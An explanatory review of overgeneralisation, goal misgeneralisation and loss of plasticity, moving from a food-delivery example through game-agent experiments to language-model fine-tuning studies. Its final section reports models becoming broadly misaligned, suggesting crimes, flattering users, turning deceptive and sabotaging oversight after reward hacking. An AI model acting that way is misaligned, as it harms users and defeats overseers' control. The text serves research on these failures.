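# Overgeneralisation and loss of adaptability in AI systems outside their training data

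## The two failures and how they differ from forgetting and going stale

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and two things can go wrong when the world stops resembling those examples. The first is overgeneralisation, in which the model goes on applying what it learned, competently and confidently, in situations where the result is wrong. The second is what researchers call loss of plasticity, in which the model becomes slower to learn from new data the longer engineers train it. A model that has lost plasticity can still give good answers, so this failure, unlike overgeneralisation, shows only when someone trains the model further.

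Two other conditions produce similar symptoms. A model may lose old skills as it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting), or it may become outdated as the world changes if nobody updates it (staleness). Further training can fix a stale model but may do little for one that has lost plasticity.

### What training measures

Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a food-delivery app might use one at checkout to predict how many minutes an order will take, based on inputs such as the distance and the number of idle riders nearby. To train the network, a program runs it on a batch of past orders and computes the error (the "loss") by comparing its predictions with the times the orders actually took. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves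 every weight a little in that direction, and repeats these steps.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes two averages. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the loss. The risk is the expected loss over the whole population from which those examples came. Engineers care about the risk but can compute only the empirical risk, which they hope is a good approximation. They are relying on new inputs coming from the training distribution, the range of situations, with their frequencies, that supplied the training data. Nothing in the procedure measures how the network behaves outside that distribution.

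Reinforcement learning replaces the error with a reward, which is a number that an agent (a program that takes actions in some environment) receives after it acts. Training makes actions that earn high rewards more likely. The same limit applies, because training uses rewards only from the environments it includes.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between the training distribution and the situations a model meets in use is a distribution shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, sorts the kinds by means of an identity from probability theory:

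P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the other unchanged.

**Changed inputs (covariate shift).** P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose the delivery company opens in a sprawling city. An eight-kilometre trip takes as long there as it would at home, but the training data held few trips of that length. In real launches, P(Y|X) can change too. *UME* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the delivery-time system at Keeta, the overseas food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained models on 60 days of orders from Hong Kong and seven Saudi cities, then tested them on ten newly launched Saudi cities. In a second test, they trained on five established markets and tested on Brazil. Cities differ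 in traffic, infrastructure and how the company dispatches riders, so the same distance can mean a different wait. A new city also has no history, which leaves inputs such as a restaurant's average cooking time blank.

In **label shift**, the label frequencies P(Y) change but P(X|Y) does not. This fits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose the company has another model that reads customers' messages and judges whether the order came late. In a week of storms, more orders arrive late, but customers with late orders write much the same messages as before. A model trained when late orders were rare will then miss too many of them.

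In **concept drift**, P(Y|X) changes over time, while P(X) may stay the same. One cause is a new traffic law. Transport for Wales' *20mph National Monitoring Report* (2025) covers 15 routes, in both directions, morning and evening, after Wales made 20 mph the default limit on restricted roads. Average journey time rose in 57 of the 60 cases, though by no more than two minutes in 44 of those. An order in a Welsh town may have the same distance, hour and restaurant as one a year earlier, but the correct delivery-time estimate has changed.

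*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what such a model estimates. In the textbook chapter's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from them alone. Likewise, the delivery company needs actual arrival times to notice the new law. The label swap also shows that no method can prepare a model for every possible shift, because each method has to assume some relation between the old data and the new.

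### Overgeneralisation and the wrong goal

Some errors on unfamiliar input are incompetence rather than overgeneralisation. With half its inputs blank, the delivery model might return nonsense, such as forty seconds for a trip across town and three hours for one next door, and customers would notice within a day. An overgeneralising model applies Hong Kong's relation between distance and time to another city, and consistently predicts a plausible 28 minutes for an order that takes 45.

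Models that fail this way are often, but not always, confident. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared models that gave a probability for each possible arrival time, which let them check those probabilities against actual arrival times. Some models were overconfident and others too cautious, especially in the new cities.

Goal misgeneralisation is the failure in which a goal carries over wrongly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formalised it for agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, the intended objective is the reward R that the designers trained on, and the behavioural objective is the reward R′ that the agent appears to maximise.

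Suppose the company trains an agent to assign couriers, using a reward R for fast deliveries. In all the training cities, the courier nearest the restaurant is also the fastest, so a reward R′ for choosing the nearest courier would produce the same behaviour. Then the company opens in a city with a wide river and two bridges. The agent still picks the nearest courier without double-booking anyone, but that courier is often across the river from the restaurant.

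Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the condition compactly. Write π for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), E for the set of training environments and E′ for the test environments. Write opt(R, E) for the policy that earns the highest expected R across E. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if some R′ exists for which

- on the training environments, π ≈ opt(R′, E) ≈ opt(R, E);
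- on the test environments, π ≈ opt(R′, E′), while opt(R′, E′) differs from opt(R, E′).

The agent behaves as an R′-maximiser both in and outside training, but an R-maximiser would behave the same way only in training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, R rewards reaching a coin, and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was during training.

This condition alone is too weak, because some reward function fits almost any behaviour. Even if the agent freezes in the new city, its behaviour fits an R′ that rewards fast deliveries in the old cities and standing still in the new one. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's actions in their definition: a mixture of agents that each maximise some reward, and a mixture of "devices", which are policies that optimise nothing. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low test reward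 and actions that are, on average, more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. Each reward function is weighted by its prior probability, so a contrived one has little effect on the comparison if the prior favours simple rewards.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement of reinforcement learning, so their definition covers any learning system. They add that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the skill, though they call this wording provisional. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, so the model need not contain a representation of the goal or a desire for it.

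The failure can occur even if R and R′ sometimes disagree in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines α as the share of training situations that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, and β as the larger share in deployment. When α is near zero, training barely penalises the proxy, and if β is near one, the proxy then fails almost everywhere in deployment. For the courier agent, α is the share of training orders in which the nearest courier was not the fastest.

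Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended objective during training but diverge from it later. Most practical problems meet both, so whether the failure occurs depends largely on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the real objective.

It matters whether a failure comes from incompetence or a wrong goal, because an improvement that reduces the first kind of failure can make the second worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Making that model more accurate reduces blunders, but if the agent scores its plans by a faulty learned reward, it also helps the agent reach the wrong result more reliably. A more precise map of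 courier positions would likewise make the agent by the river more reliable at reaching the wrong result.

### Losing plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to improve on new data within a fixed amount of further training. The fixed amount is essential, since a very slow learner might reach the same accuracy if training could go on for ever. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, define it as the share of removable error that training eliminates within the budget:

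ρ = 1 − (L_after − L\*) / (L_before − L\*)

L_before and L_after are the losses on a new task before and after the extra training, and L\* is the lowest loss that any setting of this network's weights could reach. A network's plasticity is the average of ρ over the tasks it might face. Subtracting L\* separates plasticity from expressivity, the range of patterns a network can represent. For example, a small network may have a high L\* and still reach it quickly.

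Suppose the delivery network starts in a new city with an average error of 10 minutes, and the lowest error it could reach there is 4 minutes. Two days of training bring the error to 5.5, so the network has removed 4.5 of the 6 removable minutes and ρ is 75%. After years of further training, the company opens in another, equally hard city with the same starting and lowest possible errors. Two days of training now bring the error only to 8.5, so ρ has fallen to 25% and the network has lost plasticity.

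L\* is rarely known in practice. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) divides the reduction by the whole starting loss instead, which would give 45% and 15% for the same two cities. The paper also notes that researchers variously measure plasticity by speed of learning, by the result after a fixed budget, or by comparison with a freshly initialised network. These measures can conflict. A network may learn more slowly than it once did and still beat a fresh one, in which case it has lost plasticity by the first measure but not by the third.

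The choice of test task also matters. If an experimenter records how well the network learns each task as it arrives, the tasks must be equally hard. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, avoid this requirement by periodically training a copy of the network on a task held out from the main sequence, then discarding what the copy learned.

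Loss of plasticity takes two forms. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that can no longer lower its training loss when the data change, and a network that fits the new data but does badly on fresh examples of the same kind. In the delivery case, the old network either fails to match the new city's past orders, or matches them closely but mispredicts next week's. The second failure can follow a warm start, in which a new round of training begins from the old weights instead of random ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) cites earlier work in which warm-started networks converged faster but generalised worse.

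The terminology is inconsistent. Lyle and colleagues sometimes reserve "loss of plasticity" for the failure to fit and call the poor generalisation "primacy bias", because early data interfere with later learning. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the two abilities trainability and generalisability, and treats the relation between them as unsettled. A low training error therefore does not prove that a network has kept its plasticity.

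### Forgetting and going stale

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills. Suppose the company trains its network on orders from São Paulo alone. The network learns São Paulo well, but its errors in Hong Kong, where nothing has changed, rise from 4 minutes to 15. It has plenty of plasticity but lacks stability, the retention of earlier performance. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two as a basic problem of continual learning, the practice of training one network on a stream of changing data. Holding old weights in place protects performance in Hong Kong but can slow learning in São Paulo.

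A model goes stale because nobody trains it on new data, not because it fails to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that engineers almost always train a deep learning network first, then freeze its weights and put it to use. If engineers freeze the delivery model a month before the Welsh speed limit takes effect, its estimates will be too short afterwards. This is also overgeneralisation, since the model applies an old relation between distance and time where it no longer holds, but the cause is the maintenance schedule.

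Keeta's engineers retrain their production models every three days on the latest 60 days of orders, but this still leaves a lag. If order volume is steady, about half the training orders a month after a new traffic law still date from before it.

An engineer can tell the three conditions apart by training a copy of the failing network on recent orders, then training a fresh network on the same orders for the same number of steps. If the copy recovers, the original was only stale. If the copy lags well behind the fresh network, it has lost plasticity. If the copy recovers on the recent orders but makes more errors in cities where nothing has changed, it is forgetting.

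### Which study can answer which question

Experiments on game-playing agents give the cleanest evidence about wrong goals, because the experimenter writes the reward and can then change the surroundings so that the intended goal and its proxy require different actions. They show that the failure happens and under what conditions, but not how often it happens in products. Experiments that train a language model on one task and test it on others measure how far a learned habit spreads.

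The basic test for loss of plasticity is to train one network on a long series of tasks and check whether it learns the later ones less well. Continual ImageNet, for example, uses a series of two-way image classification tasks of constant difficulty. Many of these tests switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found less of a problem when the change was gradual, so abrupt tests may overstate the danger for slowly drifting data. Very long training runs on ordinary text can test whether language models also lose plasticity.

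Mathematical analysis can show why either failure must occur under stated assumptions, but not whether a given large network satisfies them. Records of deployed models show how much accuracy falls when real-world conditions change, but they cannot reveal a loss of plasticity while the weights stay frozen. Trials of remedies, such as training methods that preserve plasticity, detectors for unfamiliar inputs and retraining schedules, measure how well each one works and what its drawbacks are.

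## Experiments on game-playing agents moved to changed environments

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in trained agents, which they originally called "objective robustness failure". They took games that other researchers had built to test whether agents cope with new levels, and changed them so that an agent could do well throughout training by pursuing a simple proxy.

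### The coin, the keys and the misleading guide

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Monsters and other obstacles stand in the way. A program generates each level at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the monsters, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

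An agent that only runs right will hit many coins by accident, which makes the failure rate hard to measure. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13%. A program that only moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues' own comparison is slightly less stark, since their agents missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would have.

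A little variety in training changed this behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents pursued it far more often in the test. Shah and colleagues scattered the training coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which proxy the agent had learned, since "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the same behaviour. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Their training algorithm, PPO, uses an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. One training run had therefore produced a different proxy in each component.

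In a second game, Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by picking up every key. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. Agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. The proxy in this game, collecting keys, was a means to the reward, unlike the proxy in CoinRun, which was only a place where the reward happened to be.

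In the third case, Shah and colleagues used an agent that had been built for a project on learning by imitation, not to demonstrate a failure. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a guide program that knew the order sometimes led the way and then dropped out at a random moment, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. For the test, the researchers substituted a guide that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it throughout and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

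The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to tell that the guide was wrong. But no guide had been wrong in training, so it had never been rewarded for leaving one. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm compared with visiting the spheres in the wrong order.

An agent that keeps learning can recover from such a mistake, but sometimes it learns too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by felling trees, which regrow faster when more of them remain. The agent learned continuously and the game never restarted. At first it felled trees so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In versions where a bare forest could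 not regrow, it felled the last tree and could not recover.

### Agents trained on two goals in turn

Each of these agents trained on a single task, whereas developers train large AI models in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how each stage affects what an agent later pursues.

Brown and Young's agents are networks of 4.8 million weights that navigate small mazes. Each training maze holds one goal object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). The agent gains 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the twelve possible objects for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy with a different red or black object as its second goal, which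 gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They left out blue second goals because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways.

Each test maze held two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair to see which object it reached first. Training had not required the agents to prefer one object over another, because each of the 108 agents had seen only one object at a time and could have earned full reward by walking to whatever object was there.

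The choices could therefore have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads B by 200 points, for example, the agent should pick A over B about 76% of the time. These scores can fit only if the agent's choices are consistent with one another. If it picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, it must pick A over C nine times in ten, because the odds multiply from 3:1 to 9:1.

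Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. This average also includes about 190 other agents, most of them trained with an unrewarded "distractor" object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, so it somewhat overstates how accurately the scores predict. Even so, the agents' preferences were largely consistent in situations not covered in training.

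Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature, to see what each agent favoured. Some features influenced the agents' preferences much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Across the single-stage agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

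Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' agents also used convolutional networks but favoured colour over shape. One of those agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows may depend on the particular objects and network.

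Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward since the first stage. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents by comparing them with agents whose first goal lacked the feature in question.

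Finally, existing preferences inhibited new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Brown and Young liken this to loss of plasticity and to gradient starvation, in which features that a network learns easily suppress the learning of others. It differs from loss of plasticity, however, because an agent might fully master the red cross task in the second stage and still have little preference for crosses, since going to red things already earns the reward.

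### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, "latent policy gradients", replaces the network with a miniature model of ten numbers. A list φ records which of ten colours and shapes an object has, with 1 for each feature present and 0 for the rest. The ten numbers, w, change during simulated training. A table of weights S sets how strongly each feature affects learning and how far training on one feature spills over to another. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. The prediction then takes five steps:

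1. Set all ten numbers in w to the same starting value, w₀.
2. Compute the value v of the first-stage goal and the probability Π = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ) that the agent reaches it.
3. Adjust w a little in the direction that raises Π + τh(Π), and repeat this 100 times. The term h(Π) is largest when Π is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain to succeed. Given enough repetitions, v settles at 1/τ.
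4. For a two-stage agent, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the second goal, starting from the w that the first stage left.
5. For a test maze with objects a and b, predict that the agent reaches a first with probability e^(v_a)/(e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.

S, τ and w₀ together contain 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young chose these numbers to make the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

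A simplified case shows why the method reproduces the experimental results. Suppose that all features are equally salient, values start at 0 and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.5 and diamond 0.5. A red cross then starts at 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. By the end, red has risen to 0.75, diamond has stayed at 0.5, and cross has reached only 0.25, half of what it would have gained from training on the red cross alone.

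Reversing the two stages swaps the values for cross and diamond. If the goals share no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 0.5 in either order. Brown and Young likewise found that order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a light precedes food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

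In the full method, S makes the split unequal. With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to "cross" as to "red".

Brown and Young compared the method with cut-down versions to see which parts matter. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. A perfect prediction would score zero.

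| Method | Error on agents left out of the fitting | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions based only on the last training stage are clearly worse, so knowing an agent's earlier training helps to predict its behaviour. Knowing the order of the stages improves predictions only a little on average, though the order matters for some pairs of goals. The right-hand column is the harder test because the method had to predict the effect of a second stage without any examples of one.

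The evidence comes from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance differences between runs could affect any single comparison, though they would affect averages over many agents less. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals that can't be divided into parts.

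### More varied levels and training against the worst case

Training on some levels in which the proxy fails can help, but making them 2% of the total is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested how large this share has to be in three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the third is a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the proxy in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, 1% was enough.

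A theorem in the same paper shows why training can fail to correct an agent that pursues a proxy if the proxy fails in only a small share of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible. If the proxy fails in a share α of the levels, an agent that always pursues it loses at most α on average, so it counts as fully trained whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

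The paper's alternative is to train the agent on its worst cases, the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own score. A second program, the adversary, searches for these levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary supplies mazes with the cheese elsewhere until running to the corner no longer scores well.

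In theory, this removes the problem. An agent that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If an agent's worst-case regret is at most ε, its average regret is also at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce the kinds of level the agent will later meet and that the reward is correct in them. It weakens if part of the level is hidden from the agent.

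Practical versions fall short of this. The simpler adversary in the experiments stored high-regret levels it came across and replayed them, and a more advanced one also edited them to make variants. In the corner game, every version worked when the cheese was moved in 1% of levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best combination succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on a program that calculated the exact best possible score for each maze, which is rarely possible outside such games.

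Without that program, the adversary had to estimate regret from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely does well by luck when chests are scarce, so the adversary underestimated regret in the levels that mattered. The more advanced adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

Other remedies aim to correct the agent without adding rewarded levels. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo as a supervisor. Given samples of the agent's routes, it identified in 80% of queries that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It then compared pairs of routes from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and its preferences supplied the reward for the last third of training. This improved test scores in seven of ten settings,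 which differed in how widely the cheese was spread during training. It did not help when the cheese had always been in the same spot.

Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm on CoinRun. It compared the training levels with unrewarded images from the new levels and produced two candidate goals. After a person picked the right goal and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

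### Asking for help

An agent might also hand over control when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using as the mentor a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent requested an action from the mentor whenever uncertainty about its own choice exceeded a threshold set from its training levels. This help raised the first agent's score with each of the five uncertainty measures tested, even when it made few requests.

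But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector that looked for unusual inputs, either in the screen image or in the agent's internal activity. This worked better, but asking at random moments did about as well, and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. They suspect random requests helped because the requests came throughout the level, including before the mistake.

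To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both far outperformed the other methods. The one given the screen image asked in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the first agent's internal activity, asked in 6.1% of time steps when there was a coin and 13.4% when there was none, mostly near ledges, where many coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's network probably does not represent the coin at all. If so, an alarm based on that network's uncertainty cannot respond to a misplaced coin.

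In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 19 environments and let agents take back control after handing it to the expert. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than a policy trained with access to the test conditions.

### From games to larger systems

Because experimenters control the whole game, these studies can establish cause and effect, but they are a poor guide to how often the failure occurs elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. Experimenters can also set the share of levels in which a known proxy fails, but nobody can measure how often an unidentified proxy fails in the varied data used to train a large system.

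It is also debatable whether "goal" is the right word for what these small networks learned. Langosco and colleagues' formal test, which compares goal-directed agents with devices, separated the two in a small grid. It gave a path to the goal's old location a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and a mostly random path about 7%. But the researchers had scripted those paths, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex games. Describing the CoinRun agent as preferring the wall to the coin is also misleading if its network does not represent the coin.

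Brown and Young's results give the word more support, since a single set of scores predicted most of an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects. But those scores describe which object an agent tends to reach, and a network that steers towards shapes resembling its training goal could produce them too. An agent whose first-stage preferences survive is also not necessarily defending its goals against retraining. In the simplified example above, the diamond keeps its value only because training on a red cross never changes it.

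## Experiments that train a language model on one task and test it on others

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers pretrain it on a large body of writing, then train it to respond as a helpful assistant. They or their customers can then fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of one task. Those examples usually fit more than one rule, just as CoinRun's levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". A set of bad answers about car repair fits both "give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice". Researchers test which rule the model has learned by asking it about other subjects. How far the learned behaviour spreads beyond the training data ranges from very far to barely at all.

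### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and varied the training data to see what it depended on.

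Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each field, then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An automated grader counted a reply as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

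Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. The correct and wrong sets used the same questions, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly an artefact of the grading, because training on obviously wrong answers produced more absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent.

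Erased safety training can't fully explain why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment on a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. That version scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problem areas. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model given the same fine-tuning.

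In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but even the most upvoted produced some. Catastrophic forgetting may partly explain this, since Zhang and colleagues point out that training on any new kind of data may overwrite safety training.

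Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for wrong answers in four fields. A reward is a number, so it carries far less information than thousands of sample answers and can't pass on a malicious tone. The model still became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it.

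More natural training data had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for texts related to broad misalignment and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. This suggests that whether the bad behaviour appears in the assistant's own replies matters.

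Traits other than malice can also spread from narrow training to other tasks. Betley and colleagues followed their first paper with *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues describe as a related case of narrow behaviour in the training data becoming broader. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists several other cases. Training models to be warmer made them flatter users more and make substantially more errors, while training on specific good traits could improve behaviour across many tests.

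### A change of character

One explanation is that a network learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and fine-tuning then makes one of them more prominent. Someone who writes insecure code for an unsuspecting customer resembles other untrustworthy characters in the pretraining text, so training the network to write such code also strengthens those characters' other habits.

Wang and colleagues tested this inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into components that are each active on relatively few inputs. They looked for the components behind the misalignment as follows:

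1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and record how active each of 2.1 million components is.
2. Select the 1,000 components whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.
3. Add each one artificially to the original model's activity, and keep those that make its answers misaligned.
4. Subtract the same components from the fine-tuned models, to see whether their answers improve.

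Of the ten components that passed, the most powerful, which the researchers labelled "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in four open models, where adding a single component made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. These interventions show that the components influence the behaviour, but calling them "personas" is an interpretation based largely on the kinds of text that activate them.

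A network may learn a whole character, even when a narrower rule fits the data equally well, because the narrower rule needs an extra condition. A rule such as "give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else" needs a condition that switches the bad advice on and off, which a general tendency towards bad advice does not. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

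Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control the size of the weight changes at each stage of training. They hoped one would teach the model the advice equally well but leave it better behaved elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference between the schedules, and in most of their experiments misalignment increased as the model fitted its training data more closely. However, changing the schedule is a mild intervention, and they tried it on only one model and dataset, so other methods may still be able to confine the misalignment to financial advice.

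Misalignment of this kind is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by training it further on just 200 harmless examples, which shows that the model could still learn.

### Selection among behaviours a model already has

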